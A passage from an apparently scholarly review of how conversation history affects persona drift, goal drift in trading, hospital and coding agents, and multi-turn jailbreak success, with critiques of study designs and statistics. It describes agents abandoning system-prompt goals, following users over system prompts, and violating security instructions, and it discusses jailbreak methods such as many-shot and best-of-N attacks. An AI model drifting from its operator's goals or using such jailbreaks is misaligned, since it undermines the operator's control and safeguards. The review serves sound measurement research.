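The longest comparison used 12 points in one session, and 17 of the 23 models drifted by at least 0.30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 and GPT-6 by almost nothing, so newer models aren't consistently steadier.

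The researchers then ran Claude Sonnet 5 on 57 sessions, testing it at every tenth of each session. Drift was already present at the first test and declined slightly afterwards. When the coding software replaced a long history with a summary, the drift score changed by only −0.03 on average. The main runs used a fixed-length window of the transcript, which could have hidden a gradual increase in drift, but runs with the full transcript showed the same pattern.

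This is evidence against the idea that the persona weakens a little with each step. It fits better with the model changing its manner when it is in the middle of a working session. Transcripts from unrelated sessions, and real transcripts in shuffled order, shifted the answers about as much as the original session did, so the exact sequence of events mattered little.

The design leaves two kinds of build-up untested. The first test comes a tenth of the way through a session, which can be more than 200 user turns into a long one, so drift might accumulate quickly and level off before it is measured. In a separate test of the early part of a session, some models drifted almost at once and others after tens of steps. More importantly, the models never read their own answers, so a slip in one answer could not lead to slips in later ones.

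Transcripts from Anthropic's Claude Code caused about twice as much drift as those from OpenAI's Codex CLI, even in the same model. The text in the assistant's turns could explain this, but the sessions also came from different users working on different projects with different tools. Running the same tasks in both programs would help separate these causes. Rewriting one program's replies in the other's style, while keeping the commands and results, would test the effect of style alone.

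### How much the latest message explains

*The Assistant Axis* gives another reason to doubt that drift simply accumulates. The axis is a direction in a model's internal activity. The researchers found it by taking the model's average activity when answering as its usual assistant and subtracting its average activity when playing other characters. A reply's position on the axis indicates how close the model is to its usual assistant state.

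For each of three models, the researchers represented the meaning of 15,000 user messages as lists of numbers to predict the position of the next reply. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. The researchers conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on its previous position.

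The figures don't establish this, because the study did not report how well the previous position predicts the next one. Suppose the position stays near −1 throughout every therapy chat and near +1 throughout every coding chat, with small random changes between replies. Any message would show which kind of chat it belongs to, so it would predict the position almost perfectly and the small changes hardly at all. This would be true whether each message set the position afresh or the model carried on from its previous reply.

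A regression could include both predictors:

P_t = a + bP_{t−1} + g(U_t) + ε_t,

where P_t is the position of reply t, U_t is the user's latest message, g is the message's estimated contribution and ε_t is random variation. A large b would suggest that the position carries over. But the user's message partly depends on the model's previous reply, as the researchers point out, so even this regression might assign some of the history's influence to the message.

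A more convincing experiment would put the same coding question into a therapy chat at turn 2 and at turn 14. If the model returned to its assistant position both times, the latest message would determine its position, and the drift would end when the subject changed. If it returned at turn 2 but not at turn 14, something in the history would be preventing the return. Replacing the model's earlier replies while keeping the user's messages would then show whether those replies were responsible.

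In one experiment, the researchers had Qwen 3 32B play one of 275 roles in its first reply and then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply lay from the assistant position, the more often the model gave a harmful answer (correlations of .39 to .52). The request to play the role was still in the conversation, so these correlations don't separate its effect from that of the model's first reply.

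### Clearing the history between questions

Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, tested the influence of conversation history by removing it in some sessions. They asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini open questions, often with the model in the role of a psychotherapy client, and counted recurring themes in the answers, such as training as punishment or fear of replacement. They varied three things: whether the conversation was therapy or an ordinary interview, whether the questioner was warm or neutral, and whether the model saw the whole conversation or answered each question in a new one. They ran 25 sessions for each of the eight combinations, 200 in all.

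Over whole sessions, keeping the history made little difference. The average effect was 0.13 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.41. Using therapy rather than an ordinary interview had a larger effect, 0.50 standard deviations. First answers averaged 2.33 themes, so the models didn't need a long conversation to produce this material. That average was the same with and without continuous history, as expected, because no history exists at the first question.

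Later answers show more influence from the history. The number of themes rose by 0.044 per question with continuous history and fell by 0.037 per question when the history was reset before each question. The fall can't be an effect of history, so it probably reflects the order of the questions, with later ones inviting fewer of these themes. The difference between the two trends, 0.081 themes per question, is therefore a better estimate of what the accumulated conversation added than the rise alone. Averaging over a whole session can hide this trend, and pooling the models can hide differences between them. On the first open question after a change of topic, continuous history greatly increased the number of themes for ChatGPT and Grok but had no clear effect on Gemini.

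The trend does not show that the models were building on their own words, because a reset removes the questioner's earlier messages as well as the model's answers, and it also shortens the text. A therapist's sympathetic replies might encourage more disclosure even if the model could not see its own earlier answers.

Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of the model's own words. Partway through a session, they told the model not to treat its earlier self-descriptions as factual memories and to answer the remaining questions afresh, but left the transcript visible. The number of themes then fell by 0.67 per answer. Gemini accounted for much of the fall, and the difference in total themes between these sessions and untouched ones could have been due to chance. The message was also a new instruction from the user, which may itself have affected the answers.

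### When an internal measure changes its meaning

Internal measures such as the Assistant Axis are attractive because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of a reply, but a direction's meaning may change over twenty turns of conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They made sure it also worked when the user had told the model to give the opposite answer to every question.

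They then replayed a conversation in which the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. On questions about chakras, the direction reversed, so false answers looked true and true ones false. The effect on general science questions was much smaller. A similar reversal followed a conversation about whether the model was conscious.

The effect of steering, which means adding a direction to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour, could also reverse. The steering test used a related direction, measured just before the model answered. Adding it in an empty conversation made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras, but adding it after the chakra conversation made "no" more likely. After the consciousness conversation, it still worked as expected. Successfully checking a direction in one long conversation therefore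 doesn't guarantee that it will keep its meaning in another.

A researcher who measured drift with a direction like this could mistake a change in the measure for a change in the persona, or miss a real change. Lampinen and colleagues studied truth and ethics rather than the Assistant Axis, and some evidence suggests that the axis keeps its meaning. When the researchers who introduced the axis limited how far Llama 3.3 70B could move along it, the model no longer encouraged suicidal thoughts in a long conversation with a distressed simulated user. It would still be sensible to recalculate the direction at several turns, or to check the effect of steering at the turn where the measurement matters.

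Replaying a script that another model had written produced much the same reversals as a conversation with Gemma itself. The change was much weaker when the assistant's turn contained a science-fiction story presented as fiction. Gemma seems to have adapted to the role that the assistant played in the transcript, whoever wrote it, which fits the imitation account better than the ownership account.

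### How far to trust a model as judge

Most persona studies use one model to judge another, and the choice of judge can change the result. In *ContextEcho*, the main judge's scores showed an average drift of 0.165 points across the 57 sessions. When the researchers tried five judges, some judges' scores showed average drift in the opposite direction. The judges agreed that some models drifted more than others, so the ranking of models is more reliable than the size of the effect.

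Judges are also much less accurate on subtle differences than on obvious ones. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models on judging how well replies matched a persona. On a strict measure of accuracy, Qwen scored .78 on an easy set and .36 on a hard one, while Llama fell from .52 to .04. Asking about a specific aspect, such as style or attitude, raised the scores on the hard set to between .55 and .62. Gradual drift is likely to resemble the hard set, because consecutive replies differ only slightly. *PersonaEval* (2025) tested whether judges could do the more basic task of identifying which character was speaking in a dialogue, and concluded that they were not yet "human enough" to judge role-play.

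Luz de Araujo and colleagues checked their judge against 250 ratings by one of the researchers. Cohen's kappa was .65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is reasonable for measuring a large average difference, but less reassuring for a small indirect effect. Subtracting one cell from another removes an error that raises every score by the same amount, but it doesn't remove a preference for long or theatrical replies, because a persona changes both length and style.

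Li and colleagues' short programs avoid these problems for instructions that are easy to check by program, such as replying in French or in exactly ten words. No simple program can check whether a reply sounds like HAL 9000. For personas like that, a researcher can have people rate a random sample of replies from every cell and cut point, and check whether the judge's errors differ across cells and cut points.

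## Goal drift

In their *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues used a stock-trading agent to compare two explanations of goal drift: the growing distance between the system prompt and the current step, and the agent's imitation of its own earlier actions. A stock-trading agent is easier to score than one that plays HAL 9000, because a program can check whether each purchase fits the goal in the system prompt.

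### A trading task with two goals

The agent manages a portfolio at a fictional hedge fund. Its system prompt tells it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. At each step, which represents one quarter of a year, it receives a budget, some news and a list of stocks, and it uses tools to look up emissions and trade stocks. The fast-growing stocks belong to heavy emitters and those of clean companies barely grow, so the agent can't serve both goals.

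Arike and colleagues tried to draw the agent away from its goal in two ways. One was pressure from news articles and emails. For example, an agent told to minimise emissions might read that low returns were hurting a pension fund's retirees. None of these messages contained an instruction to change goals, but some articles praised the new direction once the agent had drifted. The other was a temporary goal. The agent had to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The researchers fixed in advance when the fund would reach $5 billion, regardless of what the agent bought.

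They scored drift in two parts. Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that fit its goal, and ψ the share of its final portfolio in stocks that fit the temporary goal. The subscript e marks the run being scored, and b marks a baseline run with no pressure and no earlier holdings. Then

drift through action = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

drift through inaction = max(0, ψ_e − ψ_b).

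If the agent invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.20 for action. The researchers set negative differences to zero before averaging the scores over 20 runs, so chance variation alone can produce a small positive score.

The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt simply stated the goal, pressure produced action scores of .51 to .93 for agents told to maximise profit and .25 to .37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case.

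The stronger wording was less effective after a temporary goal. The longer the agents had pursued profit, the more they drifted afterwards, mostly by failing to sell their old stocks. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which never drifted through action in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, and drifted only slightly through inaction.

Arike and colleagues attribute the difference to agents imitating their own earlier decisions. An agent that faces only pressure can keep to its goal by repeating its first, correct decisions, but one that has finished a temporary goal has to stop doing what it did in every earlier quarter.

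### Distance or imitation?

To test the effect of distance, the researchers replaced everything from the profit phase with one user message that repeated a single token until it was as long as the original text. They then applied pressure during the scored quarters. Drift was much lower than with the real history, except for Haiku's inaction score, and rose only slightly as the filler got longer. This is good evidence that distance alone did not cause the drift, at least up to the longest filler, which averaged about 39,000 tokens. But a repeated token may be easy for a model to ignore, so meaningful text of the same length could have a larger effect.

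One experiment tested imitation by keeping the user's messages from the profit phase and replacing the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to drift most in this one too.

The statistical evidence is weak, and Arike and colleagues themselves call it "only suggestive". For each model and type of drift, they calculated the correlation between the original scores and the scores after nonsense replies, using five lengths of the profit phase. The correlations ranged from .16 to .89. With only five points, a correlation has to exceed about .88 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one did. Any two scores that both rise with length will be correlated, whatever causes the rise.

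Random strings are also a poor substitute for the agent's own history. An agent that imitated them would write nonsense, call no tools and receive the maximum drift score without adopting a rival goal. The test therefore measures whether a model can resume working after a run of broken replies, whereas the original question was whether sensible decisions made for one goal lead to more decisions of that kind. The two tendencies may be related, but a model could easily recover from gibberish and still copy a plausible investment strategy, or the reverse. Removing the tool results also removed information about what the agent had bought.

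A better test appears in an appendix to the *Technical Report*. At the end of the profit phase, the researchers emptied the agent's context but kept its system prompt and its portfolio. Drift through action almost disappeared, and neither score rose significantly with the length of the profit phase. This measures the effect of history with the prompt and the state of the world both held fixed, which few studies do. Owning the wrong stocks was not enough to cause the drift. The drift depended on the text in the context, which included market updates and tool results as well as the agent's replies. The updates contained no pressure during the profit phase, so the record of the agent's own decisions is the most likely cause, but nobody confirmed this by replacing only the replies with sensible text.

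The researchers also swapped histories between the models that drifted least and most. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profit phase than from its own, and Sonnet showed some drift through action when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. In both histories, the model had pursued profit and ended with more than 95% of the portfolio in high-growth stocks, so the effect, if real, must come from a subtler difference than the goal pursued. The researchers suggest that Sonnet's reasoning contained useful reminders of the final goal. However, most of the differences were not significant, and GPT-4o mini still drifted far more than Sonnet whichever history they were given.

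In all the experiments with temporary goals, the researchers generated only one profit-phase history per model and continued it 20 times. The results may therefore be much less certain than results from 20 independent runs.

One transcript suggests that a drifting agent can still read its instructions. Claude 3.5 Haiku had pursued profit for 64 quarters and then faced pressure to continue. It correctly described both phases of its instructions, including the requirement to switch to minimising emissions, but then wrote that it was in "pure performance maximization mode".

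### Taking over a drifted run

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the trading task with newer models between December 2025 and February 2026. It tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-4o-mini for comparison. Gemini and Claude each ran in a standard version and a "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers. All the models tested are older than GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, which *ContextEcho* covered.

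The new study scores the whole portfolio at each step t:

GD_t = .5 − .5 × (A_t − B_t)/T_t,

where A_t is the money in stocks that fit the goal, B_t is the money in stocks that don't, and T_t is the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, the score is simply the share in the wrong stocks. Unlike the earlier action score, it can return to zero if the agent corrects itself.

Each model worked towards profit for 30 quarters under pressure to care about emissions. All except GPT-4o-mini stayed close to zero drift. The researchers then had the other models continue one of GPT-4o-mini's drifted runs for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the profit goal consistently.

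In the formulas, the takeover is a history effect at a fixed prompt, HE(x; m, m′), rather than an indirect effect. Here x is the profit prompt, m is GPT-4o-mini's drifted history and m′ is the model's own history. The two histories differ in which model wrote them as well as in drift. To separate these two differences, the researchers would need a run in which GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal.

The user's messages may have contributed too. As in the original task, an agent that drifted received messages praising its new direction. The inherited transcript therefore probably contained praise that the other models did not receive in their own runs. Qwen3-235B mentioned "positive recognition for our Community Impact Standards" when it continued the drifted strategy, so it may have been responding to that recognition as well as imitating the earlier purchases.

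The new model also inherited the portfolio. In a made-up example, it takes over $100 million, of which $80 million is in the wrong stocks, and receives another $10 million each quarter. If it invests all the new money correctly but never sells anything, and prices don't change, its drift score after ten quarters is 80/200 = .40, entirely because of the stocks it inherited.

Something similar happened when the study used temporary goals. GPT-4o-mini first minimised emissions for 16 or 32 quarters, then spent ten more in the profit phase before another model took over. Most of the newer models identified profit as the current goal and put new money into high-growth stocks, but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited. When the emissions phase lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters.

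The researchers count the failure to sell as drift because the agent's system prompt included an instruction to reallocate its previous investments. That is reasonable, but failing to sell doesn't show that the model was copying earlier text. Qwen3-235B, working through its own temporary goal, identified two low-emission stocks as prime candidates to sell, then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". Emptying the context while leaving the portfolio in place, as Arike and colleagues did, would show whether the newer models keep old stocks even without the history.

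Each trading experiment had only ten runs, and every takeover from the drifted pressure run began from the same history. The takeover results therefore show only how models respond to that history, which could be unusually persuasive.

### Reversing the goal

In the goal-reversal test, the same model wrote the whole history. It pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers edited the original system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal and let the model continue for ten more quarters. They applied pressure against whichever goal was active, so the messages in the second phase favoured profit. They counted a model as having switched if its average drift from the old profit goal exceeded 0.8 over those ten quarters. Most runs either clearly switched or clearly did not.

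The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the thinking version of Sonnet usually switched.

Let X = 1 be the emissions prompt, X = 0 the profit prompt, M(X) the history produced under prompt X, and Y the share of runs that follow the emissions goal in the last ten quarters. The test measures Y(1, M(0)), the crossed cell of the four-cell design in which the model has the emissions prompt but a history produced under the profit prompt.

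| | History written under the profit prompt | History written under the emissions prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions prompt at the end | Goal-reversal test, Y(1,M(0)) | Not reported, Y(1,M(1)) |
| Profit prompt at the end | 30-quarter profit run, but with pressure towards emissions, Y(0,M(0)) | Not reported, Y(0,M(1)) |

The GPT and Gemini models almost always switched in this cell despite the pressure, so an emissions history could hardly have raised their score. This cell alone is therefore enough to conclude that their indirect effect in the direct-indirect split, E[Y(1,M(1))] − E[Y(1,M(0))], is close to zero or negative. A finer measure might still show some influence from the old history.

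The failures of Qwen3-235B and standard Sonnet are harder to interpret. These models might have followed the emissions goal if they had worked towards it from the start. In that case, the old history prevented the switch and their indirect effect is close to 1. But they might have given in to the pressure for profit anyway, in which case the history made no difference. Running the emissions prompt for all 25 quarters, with the same messages in the last ten, would distinguish the two explanations. Measuring the missing cell Y(0,M(1)) would show whether an emissions history is equally hard to abandon.

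The portfolio also changes along with the history. By the fifteenth quarter, the agent owns high-growth stocks that it must sell to pass the 0.8 threshold. A researcher could replace those stocks with cash and update the balance in the next message, or clear the context and keep the stocks. Testing each change separately would distinguish the effect of what the agent reads from the effect of what it owns.

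The old history also contradicts the new prompt. The model isn't told about the edit, so its transcript seems to show 15 quarters of ignoring its instructions. In one run, the thinking version of Sonnet responded, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" and planned to sell its high-emission stocks to correct the apparent mistake. A model might react differently if told that the goal had changed, though that wouldn't guarantee success either. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found that eight models fully solved tasks less often when the user revised the request over a conversation than when the user gave the final version all at once.

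The researchers designed the reversal test because they suspected that agents might be more likely to drift after reading their own messages. To test this, they would also have to give each model another model's profit history before changing the goal.

### Clearer instructions and open conflict

Some apparent drift may be a misunderstanding of the prompt. In its main experiments, *Inherited Goal Drift* included a sentence telling the agent to apply its goal to its whole budget, including earlier investments it could sell. When the paper repeated the takeover from GPT-4o-mini without this sentence, GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the goal, which it had done consistently with the clearer prompt. Most other models did about the same or slightly worse, and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally better.

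The difference between the two prompts is a controlled direct effect. A single sentence removed GPT-5-mini's drift, so the history hadn't made the model unable to follow the goal. The history may have left it unclear what to do with stocks the model already owned.

In another test, the system prompt set profit as the goal, and a user message immediately after it set a conflicting goal of low emissions. The model faced no other pressure and had no earlier history. The researchers counted a run as following the system prompt if its average drift over ten quarters was below 0.2.

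GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs, and Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often. The Gemini models and standard Sonnet mostly followed the user. Even following the system prompt in ten out of ten runs is compatible with a true rate as low as 69% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval).

Qwen3-235B tended to put the system prompt above a user's contrary instruction but failed to follow a changed system prompt after 15 quarters of its own work. Gemini did the opposite. This suggests that resisting a user's instructions and resisting the influence of its own earlier work are separate abilities in a model. A developer who tested only direct conflicts between the system prompt and the user would have judged Qwen3-235B fairly reliable and missed its problem with long histories.

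### Patients and code

The researchers also built a hospital task, in which the agent sets the order of an emergency-room queue. The system prompt tells it to put insured patients first regardless of their condition, while reports of deaths and threats of bad publicity push it to put the sickest first. The drift score is the number of patient pairs in the wrong order divided by the maximum possible number of such pairs. An agent that drifts in this task is treating patients by medical need, so resistance to drift isn't necessarily good behaviour.

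Most of the newer models drifted little over 45 steps, though standard Gemini and the thinking version of Claude drifted more. When models took over a drifted run from GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. The researchers' suggested explanation is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. How long mistakes last may also matter. Up to four patients leave the queue at each step, so earlier mistakes soon disappear, whereas unwanted stocks remain until the agent sells them. Each experiment had only five runs, and the queue task involves different values, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

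A model's trained values can affect how fast it drifts. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row under a system prompt that favoured one value over another. In one experiment, the prompt told the agent to save time by skipping a security check, while the code contained comments in favour of the check. GPT-5 mini violated the prompt in every run by the ninth task, although it had resisted pressure in the trading task. Across three pairs of values, agents were generally more likely to abandon an instruction that conflicted with security or privacy than one that supported those values.

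By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini had read many comments about security and several of its own replies that broke the rule. Saebo and colleagues did not vary the comments and replies separately, and they acknowledge that their causal analysis is limited. They could keep the comments and replace the agent's earlier code with code that followed the prompt, both in the transcript and in the files. If violations then became rarer, the agent's own earlier work would be part of the cause.

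### Rewriting the record of a game

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the record of earlier actions in games where two or three copies of a model play one another for up to 500 rounds. In their Trust Game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They receive 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. The prompt gives each player the goal of maximising its own long-run total and lists the moves and payoffs from recent rounds.

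Across seven models and four games, cooperation declined in 18 of 28 combinations as the list of past rounds grew longer. The models weren't instructed to cooperate, so this isn't drift in the strict sense, but they could also do worse at their stated goal with a longer list. In the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B averaged 8.59 points per round when shown the last two rounds and 5.19 when shown the last 80.

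To separate the effect of the list's content from that of its length, Liu and colleagues kept the list at 80 rounds and replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves, averaged over three runs.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 40 invented, 40 real | 78 invented, 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 10.6 | 84.0 |
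| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 13.5 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 31.6 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2 | 11.6 | 87.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 28.5 | 45.4 |

Replacing 78 rounds raised cooperation in all five models, though only slightly in Mistral-7B. Replacing half of them had much less effect. The half-replacement result for Llama-3.3-70B is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 35 points between runs.

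A control in another game, the Traveler's Dilemma, suggests that the models were responding to what the invented rounds contained. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after 78 invented rounds of pure cooperation, but only 3.1% of the time after an invented mixture of cooperation and defection, which is close to its 2.7% with a real history. The two Llama models cooperated almost always in every version of this game, so a history that includes defection doesn't affect every model.

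This is an effect of history at a fixed prompt, and the constant number of rounds rules out length as the main explanation. But the invented rounds changed the partner's record as well as the model's own, so the effect can't be attributed to the model's own history alone. Even a model that never imitates itself would have good reason to cooperate with a partner that appears to have cooperated 78 times. The partner also read a rewritten record, so its real moves probably became more cooperative, which would encourage the first player further. The figures therefore describe the behaviour that the two players reach together.

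The format also differs from a conversation, because the prompt lists the earlier moves and the assistant's turns contain none of the model's previous replies. To isolate how a model responds to its own past moves, a researcher could change only those moves in the list, keep the partner's moves the same, and recalculate the payoffs. The partner's moves might then look like strange reactions, such as defecting after long cooperation, so it would be best to use a partner whose moves never depended on the model's.

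## Jailbreaks over long conversations

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user can try several times, in several ways, to change the model's behaviour. If a model refuses a harmful request at turn 1 and complies at turn 5, its own replies in between may have caused the change, but most published success rates don't rule out other explanations.

### What counts as the instruction

Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly during training, so adding a safety prompt may change little. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests with a safety prompt and 93% without one. The prompt's total effect is 2 percentage points. With 400 conversations in each condition, the 95% margin of error is about ±3 points, which is larger than the effect. Even with a precise estimate, there would be little to divide between a direct and an indirect effect.

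Some system prompts affect refusals more, including the persona prompts whose fading made models safer. For ordinary safety behaviour, a researcher could instead treat the safety training as X. The versions of a model from before and after that training would each write a history, and each version would then continue both histories. A simpler option is to measure the history effect at a fixed prompt, which works even if the prompt has no effect.

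### Five attempts instead of one

Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful request 10% of the time. If someone makes the request in *k* separate conversations, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k,

where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. With five attempts this is 1 − .9^5 = .41. A five-turn conversation that succeeds 41% of the time therefore does no better than five fresh starts, although its success rate is four times that of a single attempt.

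*AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 86% within five turns and 35% in one. But at least one of five independent attempts at 35% could succeed up to 88% of the time, so these two figures can't show whether the extra turns helped.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in research on single-turn jailbreaks. In one published comparison, one method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first score used the best of 392 responses to each request and the second used only one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

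Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model with about as many attempts, though with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend repeated plain requests as the baseline that any new method has to beat.

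The formula is easy to misuse when 10% is an average over many requests. Five attempts help most when every request has the same chance of success, and not at all when some requests always succeed and the rest never do:

| How an average success rate of 10% could arise | At least one success in five attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 10% of the time | 41% |
| Success rates vary smoothly, with most near zero and a few near one | 21% |
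| A fifth of requests succeed half the time, and the rest never do | 19% |
| A tenth of requests always succeed, and the rest never do | 10% |

The second row uses a beta distribution, as do Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. This distribution has two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

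1 − [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)].

The row has α = .1 and β = .9. Feng and colleagues also found that one jailbreak method was less successful than another on a single attempt but more successful by the fifteenth, so a comparison at one number of attempts may not hold at another.

Real requests do vary widely. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, varying the random seed and temperature. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of requests received the same label (refused, partly complied or complied) every time, and most of these were refusals. The baseline should therefore come from repeating each request rather than from applying the formula to an average.

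Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of refusals as compliance, a model that always refuses will appear to comply with about 10% of requests after five attempts at each.

### Questioners who adapt and conversations that stop

A questioner who reads a refusal can reword the next request, so later attempts may succeed more often even if the model's earlier replies have no influence on the model. To control for this, a researcher can clear the model's context before each attempt but let the questioner remember everything and adapt. Alternatively, the researcher can replay recorded user messages.

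Most jailbreak conversations also stop once the model complies. The share that have succeeded by a given turn can therefore only rise, even if the model's resistance stays the same. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which studies factual errors under pressure rather than jailbreaks, measures the risk at each turn instead. This risk, called the hazard, is

h_t = d_t / n_t,

where n_t is the number of conversations that have not failed before turn t, and d_t is the number that fail at that turn. If the hazard is 10% at every turn, 41% of conversations will have failed by turn 5, but the flat hazard shows that the risk per turn has not grown. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies a similar method to safety failures in conversations of up to ten turns. It multiplies the values of 1 − h_t to estimate the share of conversations that remain safe.

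The hazard can also mislead, because the easiest requests succeed first and drop out. In the third row of the table, a fifth of requests have a 50% chance of succeeding at each turn and the rest never succeed. Each request's chance of success stays the same, but the hazard falls from 10% at turn 1 to 5.6% at turn 2 and 2.9% at turn 3, so the model may seem to grow more resistant after each refusal. This selection could also hide a rise in risk caused by the model's own replies. To avoid it, a researcher can run every conversation to the same length, whether or not the model has already complied, and score only the last reply.

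These comparisons remove different explanations for a high multi-turn success rate:

| Possible explanation | Comparison that removes it |
|---|---|
| More attempts | The same number of separate attempts at each request |
| A questioner who adapts | The same questioner with the model's context cleared each time, or a replay of recorded messages |
| Stopping at the first success | Conversations of equal length, with only the last reply scored |
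| The user's earlier messages | The same user messages, with only the model's replies replaced |

In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) sent seven models the same final requests with and without a fixed scripted conversation before them. The conversation changed success rates by −11 to +33 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of content. Extra attempts, adaptation and early stopping cannot explain these differences, but the comparison removes the user's earlier messages along with the model's replies.

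*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave five multi-turn jailbreak methods the same judges and the same limits on turns and retries, and the ranking of the methods changed substantially. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama models' internal representation of the same final exchange shifted as more earlier turns were kept.

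Researchers have so far traced little jailbreak success to either instructions or the model's own earlier replies. Published success rates don't show how often the same conversations would succeed if only the model's replies changed, and they don't come from experiments that test each safety prompt with each conversation history. The claim that a model's own replies make it less likely to refuse is therefore mostly a hypothesis.

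### Refusals can carry over too

A model that tends to repeat itself should repeat refusals as well as lapses. *Old Habits Die Hard* measures this by labelling each reply in a conversation as a refusal or not and adding two probabilities:

P(refuses | refused last time) + P(complies | complied last time).

The sum is 1 if the previous reply gives no information about the next one, and 2 if the model always repeats its previous behaviour. The average for three open models was .90 + .67 = 1.57 on one set of harmful requests and 1.59 on another. It was 1.14 and 1.33 for sycophancy and about 1.12 for factual errors, so refusal carried over most strongly.

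On the first set of requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after complying, a difference of 57 percentage points. If the previous reply caused this difference and earlier replies had no separate effect, the effect of starting with a refusal instead of compliance would shrink to 19 points after three turns and 6 after five. The study found that the latest reply mattered most, but replies two and three turns back also had some influence.

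However, the researchers put similar questions next to each other, which can produce a high score without any carry-over. For example, a model with no memory might refuse 90% of requests on one topic and 30% on another. If half the conversations are about each topic, the previous reply helps predict the next one, because a refusal makes the first topic more likely. The score is .75 + .625, or about 1.38, even though no reply has influenced another.

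When the researchers shuffled the questions so that topics changed at random, the refusal scores fell to 1.09 and 1.04. They conclude that carry-over almost disappears in incoherent conversations. That may be right, since a model's last reply is less relevant after a change of subject. But shuffling also removes the false carry-over caused by similar questions, so either explanation could account for the drop.

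A further test on one model, LLaMA-3.1, compared replies to the same question after different earlier behaviour. The refusal scores were 1.17 and 1.05, much closer to 1 than in the main results. Sycophancy scored 1.20 and 1.13, so refusal no longer stood out. Earlier parts of the conversation could still have influenced both the previous reply and the next one, and the researchers say their work does not strictly demonstrate causality.

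The evidence for carry-over is therefore weaker than the headline scores suggest, but there is some evidence of it in both directions. Earlier refusals may make a model more resistant to harmful requests, and earlier compliance may make it less resistant. Kumarappan and Mujoo's negative differences also show that a conversation can make a harmful answer less likely. Averaging over conversations could hide both effects. A researcher could test the effect of refusals by replacing a model's earlier refusals with neutral text, keeping the user's messages, and checking whether the model then refuses less often.

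### Examples that somebody else wrote

Research on long histories and refusal began with supplied text. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts containing hundreds of examples of undesirable behaviour. The assistant complies in these examples, but the model under test didn't write the replies. The results show that a supplied history can weaken refusals, but not that a model would produce such a history or that its own replies would have the same effect.

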